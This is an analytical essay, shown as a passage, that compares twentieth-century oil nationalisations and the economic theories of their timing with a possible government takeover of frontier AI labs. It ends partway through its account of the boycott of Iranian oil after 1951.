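# What oil nationalisations suggest about state seizure of frontier AI labs

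## What does it mean to nationalise an oil company, or an AI lab?

A state nationalises a private business when it takes ownership or operating control of it. Governments did this to dozens of oil companies in the twentieth century, most of them foreign-owned. By 2012, national (state-owned) oil companies controlled between 73 and 95 per cent of the world's oil reserves, according to *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?* (Mahdavi, 2014). The lower figure counts only the state company's own share of each field, while the higher one counts all the reserves in countries with a nationalised industry.

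In 2026 Americans began openly discussing whether their government should take over the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Oil is an obvious source of precedents, because governments and companies fought over it for most of a century and left good records.

Expropriation is the taking of private property by a state, with or without payment. It can happen without nationalisation, as when a government confiscates an oilfield and hands it to a friendly private firm. A government can also nationalise a company without expropriating anyone, by buying it from willing shareholders. Many writers use the two words interchangeably, though.

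### The concession system

Until the 1970s, much of the oil traded internationally was produced under concessions. A concession was a long contract in which the government of the country where the oil lay (the host government) gave one company the exclusive right to find, produce and sell the oil in a set territory. The host government normally owned the oil while it was underground, and the company owned each barrel once it had extracted it. In exchange, the company paid a royalty and, later, taxes on its profits. It also bore the loss if the wells came up dry.

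The contract that opened up Middle Eastern oil shows how large a concession could be. In 1901 the Shah of Persia granted William Knox D'Arcy, a British investor, oil rights over most of the country for sixty years, in return for 16 per cent of the annual net profits. D'Arcy had nearly run out of money by the time the drillers struck oil in 1908. The Anglo-Persian Oil Company, the ancestor of BP, took over the concession the next year.

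The company decided where to drill and how much to pump, built the pipelines and refineries, and found the tankers and buyers. Seven companies (five American, one British, one Anglo-Dutch) dominated this trade, and they brought their own experts. In 1962, the year Algeria became independent, foreigners held 562 of its 571 posts for oil managers and engineers, according to figures in *Productivity, Nationalization, and the Role of "News"* (Çakır Melek, 2014), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City.

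The split of oil money between companies and governments changed over time, but for decades the companies controlled how it was calculated. Many governments collected tax on a "posted price" that the companies set and could cut without warning. A 1943 law in Venezuela aimed to give the state half of the profits, but the state did not receive a true half until 1948. Terms also differed considerably between neighbouring countries. In Mahdavi's comparison, the British side consistently took more than Iran did from Iranian oil between 1930 and 1950, while Saudi Arabia and the American side split the money from Saudi oil almost evenly.

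### Four ways to take a company

Kobrin (1980), in *Foreign enterprise and forced divestment in LDCs* (less developed countries), distinguished four ways a government can end such an arrangement: formal expropriation, intervention, forced sale and contract renegotiation.

Formal expropriation is a taking by law or decree. In the classic case, President Lázaro Cárdenas of Mexico decreed the expropriation of the American and British oil companies on 18 March 1938, and a new state company, Pemex, took over their fields. In an intervention, the government, or people acting with its approval, take control without first transferring legal ownership. In the summer of 1960, Cuban officials took over the refineries of Texaco, Esso and Shell, which had refused to process Soviet crude. Cuba formally nationalised the American firms in August.

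In a forced sale, the owner agrees to a price and signs a contract, but does so because the alternative looks worse. Saudi Arabia bought a majority of Aramco, the American consortium that held its concession, by 1974 and the whole of it by 1980. The industry's euphemism for such gradual purchases was "participation". Contract renegotiation is also a form of nationalisation when the new terms transfer ownership as well as money. In 2006 and 2007 Venezuela required foreign companies to convert their contracts into joint ventures in which the state company, PDVSA, held the majority.

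Each of these could happen to an AI lab. A legislature could pass an act transferring the lab's shares to the state. Officials could install an administrator during an emergency and leave the legal questions for later. Ministers could press the owners into selling a controlling stake, or use the government's buying power to rewrite contracts until the government decided what the lab trained and for whom.

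Milder measures fall just outside the definition. The Defense Production Act, a US law of 1950, lets the president direct private production for national defence, but an order to serve the military first would leave a lab's owners and managers in place. A long enough series of such orders might amount to operating control, and people will disagree about where the line falls. The same problem arises in research on oil companies. Mahdavi counts a company as national when the state owns a majority of it, but notes that France, Italy and Britain have at times held only a "golden share", which let the government outvote everyone else on key decisions without owning most of the company.

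### From Mexico to the 2000s

Soviet Russia had already taken its oil industry in 1918, and Bolivia had seized the holdings of the American company Standard Oil shortly before Mexico acted. The dates that matter most for the later story are these:

- 1938: Mexico expropriates the foreign companies.
- 1951: Iran nationalises the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, the former Anglo-Persian.
- 1971 to 1976: Algeria takes 51 per cent of the French companies' operations and Libya takes BP's, both in 1971. Iraq follows in 1972, Saudi Arabia gains its majority in 1974 and Venezuela nationalises in 1975.
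- 2006 and 2007: after a steep rise in oil prices, Algeria, Bolivia, Ecuador, Russia and Venezuela expropriate foreign investors.

Kobrin (1985) argues in *Diffusion as an Explanation of Oil Nationalization* that there was a long gap in oil nationalisations after 1951 because the companies had shut Mexico and Iran out of world markets, which deterred other governments. In his account, the North African takeovers of 1971 were the first sign that this punishment no longer worked.

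The number of takeovers depends on what one counts. Mahdavi finds 45 oil nationalisations since the 1930s, counting each founding of a majority state-owned oil company as one. The list therefore includes Canada, which set up Petro-Canada in 1975, although that had very little in common with Mexico's nationalisation. Çakır Melek covers all industries in developing countries and uses Kobrin's unit, the "act", which is the forced divestment of any number of firms in one industry, in one country, in one year. Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, explains that counting individual firms would mislead, because the huge International Petroleum Company in Peru cannot sensibly be equated with 233 tea estates in Sri Lanka.

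On that measure governments carried out 703 acts between 1922 and 2006, more than half of them from 1970 to 1976. Petroleum accounts for 18 per cent, or roughly 127 acts. That is nearly three times Mahdavi's total, probably in large part because the same country can appear more than once. Under Mahdavi's rules a country counts once unless it privatises in between, whereas Algeria alone took oil assets in 1967, 1970, 1971, 1974 and 1976. Both counts peak in the 1970s, and Kennedy reports from Kobrin's work that by 1976 developing countries had almost completely nationalised their petroleum and mining.

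In *The Twilight of Resource Nationalism*, Ostrowski argues against seeing oil nationalisations as a wave that returns every thirty years or so. Revolutionary states carried out the takeovers of the 1920s and 1930s, newly independent states carried out those of the 1960s and 1970s, and the disputes of the 2000s set state-capitalist governments against free-market ideas. High prices occurred in more than one of these periods, but decolonisation, which Ostrowski considers vital to the 1970s takeovers, did not. An argument from "the oil nationalisations" to AI should therefore specify which ones it means.

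### The parts of a frontier lab

An oil company in a host country depended on reserves, wells, refineries, technicians, and the tankers and buyers it needed to sell its crude. A frontier lab has counterparts to some of these.

An AI lab's closest equivalent to oil reserves is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, much as whoever held an oil field could pump it. But reserves sit in one place and run down with use, while weights fit on a few hard drives and don't wear out, though newer models soon make them less valuable. A thief or an official can also copy weights without depriving the owner of them. Under an oil concession, the host state already owned the oil, and nationalisation cancelled a company's right to extract it, whereas no government starts out owning a model's weights.

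Compute, the chips and data centres that train and run the models, corresponds to wells and refineries. It is bulky, expensive and fixed in place, and it needs a great deal of electricity. But the concession companies generally owned their installations, while labs rent much of their compute. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two-thirds of the world's cloud market. A state that took over a lab with no data centres of its own would acquire rental contracts, and would have to deal separately with the companies that own the data centres.

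An AI lab's code and data are only loosely comparable to an oil company's geological surveys and drilling logs. The code includes the training methods and the software that serves customers. The data include text and images gathered in bulk, as well as the work of people paid by labs, usually through outside platforms, to rank answers or label pictures. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, has urged countries to treat their data as a kind of natural resource, which is about as close as anyone comes to claiming for AI what host governments claimed for oil.

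An AI lab's staff correspond closely to an oil company's foreign technicians, because both industries depend on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and cannot hand over in documents. In a lab, the people with this knowledge include those who test models for dangerous behaviour and decide whether a model is fit to release.

A lab's customers correspond to the tankers and buyers in the oil trade. A refinery that bought a cargo of crude owned it and could do as it liked with it, but most of a lab's customers never hold the model. They send requests to it on a distant server, and the lab can cut them off.

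An AI lab's need for investors' money has no good counterpart in a mature oilfield. The owners had invested their capital long before the big seizures, and oil sales covered the fields' costs. Oil companies did need new money for exploration, but a government could neglect that for some years and still have oil to sell. A lab has to keep raising money to train its next model, because rivals quickly overtake the current one.

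### AI sold like a concession

Yew and colleagues have made the most detailed comparison between AI and oil concessions. They compare the sale of "sovereign AI" to governments with the dealings of American and British oil companies in the Middle East before nationalisation. "Sovereign AI" here means data centres, cloud services and language models that companies sell with the promise of national independence.

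Aramco described its business in Saudi Arabia as an "Arabian-American Partnership" and hired historians and political scientists to write up its part in building the nation. NVIDIA uses the same language of partnership and national leadership. When Iran and the Anglo-Persian company quarrelled over royalties, the company responded with elaborate formulas, which turned a dispute about who should run the oil into one about accounting. The paper finds something similar in sovereign cloud services, where technical controls such as encryption substitute for authority over the service, and an American provider can still switch it off. British oil companies ran training schemes that made local workers more productive without preparing them to run an oil operation. NVIDIA, which has trained more than 100,000 developers in India, teaches its customers to build on NVIDIA products. Commercial use of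 one NVIDIA toolkit requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per chip per year.

The paper acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Oil companies signed contracts to extract a resource from the host country's ground, whereas AI companies bring their product with them and present it as something any country can "grow". Yew and colleagues reply that AI companies also take things from the host country, including land, electricity, data and cheap labour. Scale AI, for example, paid its annotators $21.55 an hour for work in German and $1.43 for work in Telugu.

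That reply is fair, but it supports a claim about dependence more than one about property. A host country that expelled its oil company still had the oil, whereas a government that expelled its AI supplier would have the chips and perhaps some models that it could no longer update. Much of the AI evidence is also the sellers' own publicity, particularly NVIDIA's blog posts from 2019 to 2025. It is good evidence of how they pitch the product but weaker evidence of how the buyers have fared.

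### Whose company is it?

The biggest difference between the oil and AI cases is who owns the assets. Governments that nationalised oil seized the assets of foreign companies, while most discussion of seizing AI labs is about a government taking over domestic companies, above all the United States and the labs based there. If a lab has data centres abroad, a foreign government could still seize them, and the oil record is a closer guide to that case.

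A few states have taken over parts of their own country's oil industry, but these cases were comparatively mild. In 1914 the British government bought 51 per cent of Anglo-Persian, with the company's agreement. Canada built Petro-Canada partly from stakes in existing Canadian ventures and later sold it off. The United States never nationalised its oil industry, even in 1974, when the chance was highest in Mahdavi's statistical model, at about 10 per cent.

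## Why did governments seize foreign oil companies when they did?

Host governments had plenty to gain from taking over their oil, but that motive alone does not explain the timing, because most of them left foreign concessions in place for decades first. Drillers struck oil in Iran in 1908, for example, but Iran did not nationalise until 1951.

Scholars have mostly pointed to the company's weaker position once it has invested, high oil prices, the example of other countries, a feeling of being cheated, and rulers' fear of losing power. Several of these causes can work at once, but they don't all predict the same takeovers, so we can check each against the cases it ought to explain.

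### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon set out the best-known account, the "obsolescing bargain", in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A company and a host government strike a deal that favours the company, and the deal goes out of date once the company has invested.

Before anyone has drilled, a government doesn't know whether its territory holds oil, and it lacks the money and geologists to find out. An oil company has both and can take them to another country, so the government offers generous terms. Once the company finds oil, it pays for wells, pipelines and a refinery that it cannot take with it if it leaves. By then the risk of dry wells, which justified the generous terms, has passed, and local staff have started to learn the business. The government can now ask for more, and the company will accept considerably worse terms before it abandons what it has built. *From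 the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) summarises this pattern as bargaining power that starts with the company and shifts to the host government over time.

Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one side makes an investment it cannot take back and the other side then changes the terms. *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, by Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, formalises Vernon's idea with a model of this kind. Companies can partly protect themselves by paying more of their taxes late in a project's life, because a government that seizes early then loses those later payments. Paltseva, Toews and Troya Martinez (2023) argue that oil and gas companies do this, and delay payment more where legal institutions are weaker.

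The Latin American takeovers of the 2000s fit Vernon's pattern well. In the 1990s, private investment had greatly increased oil production and reserves in Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Ecuador and Venezuela. *Comment to “Oil Production in Latin America”* links the later seizures to that success and to rising oil prices. Data from a wider set of countries provide some statistical support. *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation* (Stroebel and van Benthem, 2013) uses a country's total past oil and gas production as a rough measure of local expertise. An increase of one standard deviation in that total (roughly, a typical difference from the average) was associated with an extra 0.79 percentage points in the yearly chance of expropriation.

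Other evidence for Vernon's account is weaker. Mahdavi tested whether the risk of nationalisation rises with the years since a country first produced oil, as it should if bargains simply go out of date with time. The estimate was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Vernon's account also explains why a company is vulnerable better than why a government acts in a particular year, because bargains go out of date gradually, whereas takeovers bunched in the early 1970s. Writers have often added high oil prices to explain the timing, and Ostrowski complains that for decades they have assumed the combination of outdated bargains and high prices lies behind every sort of dispute between companies and resource-rich states.

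### This year's prize and the future loss

High prices make an oilfield more valuable, but they don't by themselves explain why a government would seize it. Foreign companies usually produced oil more efficiently than the state could, so a government might have done better to tax them heavily instead. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) models why governments sometimes seize the companies anyway.

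In the model, a government can promise not to seize the field, but no higher authority will enforce the promise. The company can't bind itself to pay very high taxes either, as Guriev, Sonin and Kolotilin noted in *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector*, the first version of the paper. The contract therefore survives only while each side gains more from honouring it than from breaking it. The government seizes the field when the immediate gain exceeds the future income it would lose.

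Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state company would make 70 per cent of the profit that the foreign company makes from the same field, and that the state would keep all of it. The foreign company pays 60 per cent of its profit in tax. Seizing the field would also cost the government 30 in future income, because other investors would stay away.

| | Profit of 100 | Profit of 400 | Profit of 100, short-sighted ruler |
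|---|---|---|---|
| Tax from the foreign company | 60 | 240 | 60 |
| Income if the state runs the field | 70 | 280 | 70 |
| Immediate gain from seizure | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Future loss, as the ruler values it | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| Decision | wait | seize | seize |

The government's immediate gain from seizure is always a tenth of the profit, so a government that values the future loss at 30 will seize once profits pass 300. If it seizes at 400, it gains 40 that year, but the company loses the 160 it would have kept, so 120 of profit disappears. The government still comes out ahead, because its gain exceeds the future loss of 30 and it doesn't bear the company's loss.

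The ruler in the last column cares little about the future, perhaps because someone else will probably be in power by then, and so will seize even when oil is cheap. In an article for VoxEU, an economics site, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin argue that checks and balances protect companies by making the government consider the country's long-term interest. The model therefore predicts more seizures when oil prices are high, and more where little restrains the ruler.

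The figure of 30 covers several kinds of cost. In *Pricing expropriation risk in natural resource contracts*, Schwartz and Trolle list less efficient production, compensation to the owners, and a loss of confidence among other investors. They treat seizure as an option that the government can use at any time. The government may therefore have reason to wait even when seizure would be profitable, since it might be more profitable later.

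### Why a price-linked tax does not settle the matter

*Denying Temptation to Grab* points out that a government could simply take a constant share of the company's earnings if contracts were fully credible. When they are not, raising the tax rate as the oil price rises seems an easy way to prevent seizure. In the illustration, a tax of 65 per cent on a profit of 400 would bring the government 260. Its immediate gain from seizure would fall to 20, which is less than the future loss of 30, and the company would keep 140 instead of nothing. A top rate of 70 per cent would remove the temptation.

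Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin reply in VoxEU that such a tax depends on someone outside the deal to enforce it. The government both enforces the contract and is a party to it, so it can always ask for more than the agreed rate. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the government in the illustration would be worse off if it seized the company, so it would want to honour the 65 per cent tax even without outside enforcement. Earlier theorists had shown that a well-designed contract should prevent every seizure, as long as both sides know all the relevant facts.

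The model therefore also has to include the company's incentives. When the tax bill is very large, the company might gain by keeping the year's revenue and not paying. This limits how high a workable tax can be, and when oil prices are high enough, the limit may be too low to satisfy the government.

Stroebel and van Benthem doubt this part, because oil companies tend not to break their tax agreements. They offer two other reasons why seizures happen. The first is that the company doesn't know how much a seizure would cost the government. In the illustration, when the profit is 100, a tax of 60 is enough to keep the patient ruler from seizing, but the short-sighted one has to receive 65. A company that can't tell them apart could pay 65 to either ruler, but it would then want to pay less when prices are low, which is when a government dependent on oil most needs the money. The best contract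 for both sides may therefore carry some risk of seizure.

Their second reason is that real contracts barely respond to the oil price. Stroebel and van Benthem examined 2,468 agreements in 38 countries outside OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries, using a commercial simulator that calculates the tax due at any price. The agreements combined royalties, bonuses, production shares and profit taxes in many ways, but the government's total take nearly always rose in a straight line with the price. Few countries had a tax rate that rose steeply when oil became expensive.

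They suggest several explanations for this but could not test them. Governments tend to reuse the taxes they already have. A company that raises the possibility of expropriation during negotiations may appear to distrust its host, while a government that asks for steep tax rates when prices are high may appear likely to seize the company. Steep rates also encourage companies to shift profits abroad on paper, for instance by overstating their costs. Engel and Fischer nevertheless describe cases in which steeply rising taxes would leave everyone better off, including the investor, by reducing the risk of seizure. A better tax would probably have prevented some takeovers, but there is no good reason to think it would have prevented them all.

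### What the figures show about prices and institutions

The first version of the Guriev study covered 73 nationalisations of foreign-owned oil companies between 1960 and 2002, and the published version extended the period to 2006. Most of the takeovers happened in the 1970s, when oil was expensive. They almost stopped in the 1980s and 1990s, then returned with high prices in the 2000s. Seizures were more likely when the oil price was above its long-run trend and when political institutions were weak. The results held when Guriev and colleagues compared each country only with itself at other times, so they are not explained by some countries being more inclined to seize companies.

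Stroebel and van Benthem criticised the data for including many countries that produced no oil or gas, and so had nothing to expropriate. When they kept only producing countries and controlled for income and output, a one-standard-deviation rise in the oil price was associated with an increase of 0.84 percentage points in the yearly chance of expropriation. The effect of constraints on the ruler shrank and was no longer statistically significant. A higher commercial score for how safe a country is for investors still predicted fewer seizures, but this isn't very surprising because the score partly measures the risk of expropriation itself.

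Mahdavi studied a different set of events, the founding of state oil companies, in 62 oil-producing countries from 1945 to 2005. Because nationalisations are rare, Mahdavi used a Bayesian model, which starts from an initial estimate (a "prior") and revises it using the data. Some priors came from earlier research and others from interviews with oil consultants in Dubai, who put the chance of nationalisation in a typical country at about 0.5 per cent a year. The main findings hardly changed when Mahdavi used uninformative priors or conventional methods.

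The estimated chance of nationalisation was roughly 1 per cent a year when the oil price was at its average level, and about 4 per cent when the price was three standard deviations above average. At 4 per cent a year, a country would have about a one in three chance of nationalising within a decade. The estimate was 3 per cent for a full autocracy and under 1 per cent for a full democracy. Joining OPEC raised it from 1 per cent to nearly 5 per cent.

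The largest price jump in the data came between 1973 and 1974, after the Arab oil embargo. The estimated chance that a government would nationalise rose in all 29 countries that had not yet done so, from about 9 to 34 per cent in Gabon and from 35 to 62 per cent in Qatar.

The finding about prices is the most secure of these. When Mahdavi ran the analysis on Guriev's list of expropriations, the price effect remained, but the difference between democracies and autocracies disappeared. The OPEC finding also needs some caution, because Mahdavi used membership as a stand-in for resentment of foreign companies, and governments that already resented the companies were probably more likely to join. Becoming a founding member in 1960 raised Saudi Arabia's estimated chance of nationalising from 4 to 11 per cent, but it did not gain control of Aramco until 1974.

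### The example of other countries

Algeria and Libya acted in 1971, two years before the great price jump, so prices alone can't explain the start of the 1970s wave. Kobrin explains the sequence by what governments learned from one another. A government considering a takeover did not know how hard the companies could retaliate, but it could learn from earlier cases. The boycotts of Mexico and Iran made governments more cautious, while the takeovers in North Africa encouraged them to act. Kobrin tested this idea statistically and found it consistent with the data.

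The Libyan case also shows that an unrelated political dispute could determine when the first seizure happened. Libya announced the nationalisation of BP's interests in December 1971 in response to Britain's failure to stop Iran from occupying three islands in the Persian Gulf. Neither the price of oil nor the terms of the concession explains why it chose that week. Once Libya had succeeded, other governments could infer that they might too.

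Mahdavi found that takeovers in one year raised the chance of others in the next, though the effect largely faded after two years. When Mahdavi counted earlier nationalisations in a country's own region, that count was a strong predictor and the worldwide count no longer made a difference. The estimated effect of the oil price also fell by about two-thirds, which suggests that some of the apparent response to high prices was a response to takeovers in neighbouring countries.

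This may not all be imitation, because neighbouring oil states often dealt with the same companies, attended the same OPEC meetings and shared political ideas. But in some cases there is direct evidence of copying. When Getúlio Vargas's government in Brazil set up a national oil agency in the late 1930s, its energy commission cited the state companies of Bolivia and Argentina as examples to follow. Brazil was copying a model of ownership, which differs slightly from Kobrin's point about governments learning that the companies were weak.

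### Iran, Saudi Arabia and the sense of being cheated

Iran in 1951 is the hardest case for these explanations. Oil prices were low, the government faced more checks on its power than most undemocratic governments did, and the companies had punished Mexico, the most prominent earlier example of nationalisation. Mahdavi's model therefore gives Iran a low chance of nationalising then.

Mahdavi argues that the missing factor was a widespread belief that the British were taking an unfair share, and supports this by comparing Iran with Saudi Arabia. Between 1943 and 1951, Iran received 27 per cent of the revenue from its oil, while Saudi Arabia received 62 per cent of the revenue from its own. Over a slightly longer period starting in 1938, the British side collected about three times as much from Iranian oil as Iran did.

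Iranians knew about such differences. In 1949 the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company agreed to raise its payments, but not to the equal split that Iranian politicians wanted. Hossein Makki, an opposition member of parliament, pointed out that the agreement would give Iran seven shillings a ton while Iraq was negotiating for eighteen and Venezuela was getting about thirty. Britain told the prime minister to take the agreement or leave it. Parliament refused it, then refused it again in 1951. Haj Ali Razmara, by then prime minister, spoke out against nationalisation in March 1951, and a member of the militant group Fedayan-e Islam assassinated him a few days later. Within two weeks, both houses had passed Mohammad Mossadegh's nationalisation bill.

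The Saudi king also wanted more money. In 1948 the Saudi government asked Aramco whether some of the income tax it paid to the United States could go to Saudi Arabia instead. On 30 December 1950, less than three months before the Iranian vote, the company signed an agreement to split its profits equally with the Saudi state. The US Treasury bore much of the cost, so the concession was fairly cheap for Aramco. Mahdavi credits the agreement with delaying expropriation until 1974.

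The comparison is strong evidence that fairness mattered, but it can't show how much. By Mahdavi's own figures, the 1949 talks had brought the Iranian split close to the Saudi one, so the resentment must have come largely from earlier years or from something other than money. Abdelrehim, Maltby and Toms record in *Oil Nationalization and Managerial Response* that Iran publicly accused the company of discriminating against Iranians in its employment policies as well as dividing profits unfairly. With only two countries, it is also hard to separate the effect of the terms from the effects of the particular company and government.

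Oil executives at the time believed that giving host governments an adequate share of the proceeds could protect against nationalisation. Eugene Holman, the president of Standard Oil of New Jersey, made this argument to shareholders in 1951, saying that a government granting a concession could rightfully expect such a share.

### Insecure rulers

Mahdavi (2020), in the *Power Grab* chapter *Why Nationalize?*, emphasises regime strength in comparing Iran and Saudi Arabia. Both governments learned in the late 1940s that other countries had better terms with oil companies. The strong Saudi regime left the industry in private hands, while the weak Iranian regime nationalised it.

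The book argues that rulers nationalise to stay in power. It focuses on operational nationalisation, in which the state runs production itself rather than owning a company while foreigners keep pumping. A ruler first learns that the current contract is a poor one. A secure ruler then asks for better terms and leaves production to the foreign company, because that will bring in more money over the long run. An insecure ruler takes over production and pumps faster to raise cash quickly, either to buy support or to pay off rivals. The insecure ruler is much like the short-sighted one in the illustration above, who counts a future loss of 30 as only 5.

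This contradicts the view in some earlier research that strong rulers were more likely to nationalise because they could better withstand the consequences. Five scholars who discussed the book in a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable admired it, but raised objections that affect how far one can rely on its main claim.

Bauerle Danzman, in *Book Review Roundtable*, points out that the theory largely leaves out the company's choices. A company that gives one government better terms will face the same demand from others, so it has reason to resist. It may still give way to a strong ruler it expects to deal with for many years, but it has less reason to do so for a weak ruler who may soon be gone. Weak rulers might therefore nationalise because companies refuse to renegotiate, rather than because the rulers prefer to take over. The statistics would look the same either way. In the two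 Iranian episodes, the government did try to renegotiate before it nationalised, which supports this reading.

Duffield questions how anyone can tell whether a ruler felt insecure. The book's statistics use the age of the regime, with older regimes counting as more secure. By that measure the Shah of Iran should have felt fairly safe in 1973, when he took full control of the oil industry, and the book offers no direct evidence that he didn't. Iraq also fits the theory poorly. Its governments changed often before 1968, but it was the more stable Baathist regime that took over production in 1972. Duffield adds that even a secure ruler may nationalise to prove the country's independence, or to avoid looking more submissive than other OPEC members.

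Mahdavi's 2014 article gives some support for the link with regime age. With Guriev's list of expropriations, older regimes were clearly less likely to seize oil companies. With Mahdavi's own list, the estimate had the same sign but was too uncertain to add much support. Young regimes also differ from old ones in more than their security. Many came to power through revolution or independence and may have had ideological reasons to expel foreign companies.

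Musgrave objects that the theory treats nationalisation as mainly a domestic matter. Before the 1970s, a ruler had to consider how powerful foreign governments would react. After a Western-backed coup overthrew Mossadegh in 1953, any ruler planning to nationalise could see that he might be overthrown too. Musgrave therefore finds the theory more convincing for the period after 1970. This fits Kobrin's account, in which fear of punishment held governments back until 1971. Insecurity may help to explain which governments acted once that fear had faded, but it can't explain why so many acted in the same few years.

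Slaski asks whether the theory applies only to oil, since any business that needs a lot of capital and yields easy profits might tempt a ruler in the same way. Weinthal notes that the book doesn't settle whether nationalisation keeps rulers in power in the long term. The shah lost his throne six years after taking over the industry, while Muammar Qaddafi of Libya lasted until 2011.

### Why the United States never did it

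The other well-known failure of Mahdavi's model is the United States. The model put the chance of nationalisation there at one in ten at most, so its not happening is not a bad miss in itself. But the model leaves out who owned the companies.

Most American oil companies belonged to Americans, so several of the causes of seizure were weaker in the United States. Congress could tax the companies without negotiating a concession, and they could not easily move their oilfields or headquarters beyond its reach. The government kept price controls on domestic crude in the 1970s, and Congress passed a tax on windfall profits in 1980. Voters were angry with the oil companies, but they could hardly accuse foreigners of stealing the country's oil, much of which belonged to private landowners anyway.

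Canada is a useful comparison with the United States. It was a neighbouring democracy that faced the same price shock, but American companies controlled much of its oil industry. In Mahdavi's model, Canada's chance of nationalising peaked around 1975, the year it founded Petro-Canada. Foreign ownership is the most obvious difference between the two countries, although Canada's takeover was so mild that it is weak evidence about seizures.

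Some of the model's other failures stem more from how nationalisation is defined. Sudan's estimated chance of nationalisation was highest in the late 1970s, when its government was nationalising farms, factories and banks, but it left its young oil industry alone until 1996. Uganda's estimated chance was 0.28 per cent in 2012, when it approved a state oil company that did little more than oversee contracts with foreign producers. The model did better with Bolivia, whose chance rose from about 0.2 per cent in 2005 to 4.8 per cent in 2006, when it nationalised its oil and gas.

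## How did the oil companies fight back?

A government that seized an oilfield gained the wells and perhaps a refinery, but the foreign company usually kept the tankers, the overseas customers and the loyalty of its senior engineers. The company could call its staff home, refuse to carry the oil, sue anyone who bought it, and pump more in other countries to make up the loss. It could also try to stay by offering better terms. The companies used some of these methods in Mexico after 1938 and all of them in Iran after 1951. Mexico's oil exports fell by about half, while Iran's almost stopped.

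### Mexico after 1938

The Mexican dispute began over wages. In March 1938 a federal labour board awarded the oil workers a package worth $7.3 million a year and more control over hiring, and the Supreme Court upheld it. The companies refused to comply, and Cárdenas expropriated 17 American, Dutch and British firms, by the count in Jayne's *Diplomacy of expropriation* (1998).

Maurer argues in *The Empire Struck Back* (2011) that the American companies could take the gamble because their Mexican fields were expensive and in decline. They also wanted to show unions in other countries, such as Venezuela, that they would not give way. Mexican Eagle, a subsidiary of Royal Dutch/Shell, had more at stake because it produced over 60 per cent of Mexico's oil and controlled Poza Rica, the only promising new field.

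After the seizure the companies organised a boycott of Mexican oil, and Britain officially joined it. Mexico's exports fell by half, according to the U.S. State Department's *Mexican Expropriation of Foreign Oil, 1938*. The companies also used publicity to warn American tourists to stay away. Mexico's tourism receipts fell by a third that year, but tourism was still a small business, and polls suggested that Americans cared little about the expropriation.

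The companies had less success in court. They argued that the oil still belonged to them, so anyone who bought it from Mexico was buying stolen goods. An American federal court dismissed a claim to oil worth $1.7 million because sovereign immunity protects foreign states from lawsuits. Belgian and Dutch courts ruled similarly. In France, Mexican Eagle won at first, but an appeal court reversed the decision and made it pay damages to distributors who had waited ten months for their oil.

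Once it was clear that the courts would not enforce the boycott, American middlemen arranged to barter Mexican oil for goods from Germany and Italy. Nazi Germany became Mexico's main customer. A British minister acknowledged these sales in Parliament in December 1938 (Hansard, 1938). The war soon closed the German market. In May 1940, TIME's *MEXICO* (1940) reported exports of about 45,000 barrels a day, against the 200,000 that Cárdenas had promised. The article, which was hostile to the takeover, also reported that the government was dismissing one oil worker in six.

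Pemex survived largely by selling oil to Mexicans, whose demand was growing fast. It still relied on foreign suppliers, because Mexico made no drilling equipment, pipes, casings or tanks. In 1940 Cárdenas asked the workers to let Pemex suspend the disputed wage award until it had paid the old owners and modernised its equipment. Pemex expanded the Poza Rica oil field only after the United States began lending it money in 1943.

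The companies stayed united until 1940, when the American firm Sinclair made its own settlement. Mexico agreed to pay it $8 million and to sell it 20 million barrels at 25 cents below the market price. The other companies held out longer.

Maurer thinks the companies' own sanctions failed and gives more weight to pressure from Washington, while Kobrin thinks the boycott succeeded. The evidence suggests it partly succeeded, since it made exporting slow and costly, but Mexico still had some foreign buyers and a growing market at home.

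### The British staff leave Abadan

Iran depended far more on exports than Mexico did, and its oil industry was larger. The refinery at Abadan was the biggest in the world. In 1949 foreigners held 3,095 of the industry's 7,438 salaried posts, according to *If I deserve it, it should be paid to me*, a social history of Iran's oil workers (Jefroudi, 2017). At the top of the scale in Abadan, Iranians held 18 of 210 posts.

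The Iranian government did not want the British staff to leave at once. Its nationalisation law of 1 May 1951 provided for replacing foreign experts gradually, and the new National Iranian Oil Company offered them jobs. The British staff refused, and most left in August.

The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company had withdrawn most of its staff, but Iran expelled the last 300 or so. On 12 September Mossadegh, by then prime minister, told the American envoy Averell Harriman that they must join Iran's national oil company within fifteen days or leave. Harriman would not pass the demand on to the British. Iran then ordered the staff out, and they left on 3 October (Norouzi, 2026, *Text of Premier Mossadegh's Order (Sept. 1951)*).

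Iran had little success finding technicians elsewhere. Britain pressed Germany, Sweden, Austria and Switzerland to stop technicians, lawyers and accountants from leaving to work for the Iranian company. Jefroudi takes this from the memoirs of Manucher Farmanfarmaian, a senior Iranian oil official who was not neutral but was well placed to know.

Iranians filled the vacant posts and kept the equipment in working order. In February 1954 experts from eight foreign oil companies, including Anglo-Iranian, spent six days inspecting the oilfields. They found everything except the transport unexpectedly well kept, although supervisors and spare parts were in short supply.

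Torkild Rieber, an American oilman who advised the World Bank, thought Abadan could have produced seven times as much as it did if Iran had had buyers. He estimated that foreign companies would need to bring back at most 500 technicians, whereas the industry had employed more than 4,000 foreigners in 1949. Losing customers was therefore a bigger problem for Iran than losing foreign staff.

### Empty berths and replacement oil

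Anglo-Iranian's tankers stopped calling at Abadan at the end of June 1951, three months before the last British staff left. The storage tanks soon filled, and the refinery had to cut production. The other big oil companies also refused to buy or carry Iranian oil. The country's output fell from 242 million barrels in 1950 to 10.6 million in 1952, according to Iran's Foreign Ministry (2025). Most of what remained was for use within Iran.

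The Iranian company kept its regular workers on full pay and sent some to repair roads in Abadan. About 15,000 contract workers lost their jobs.

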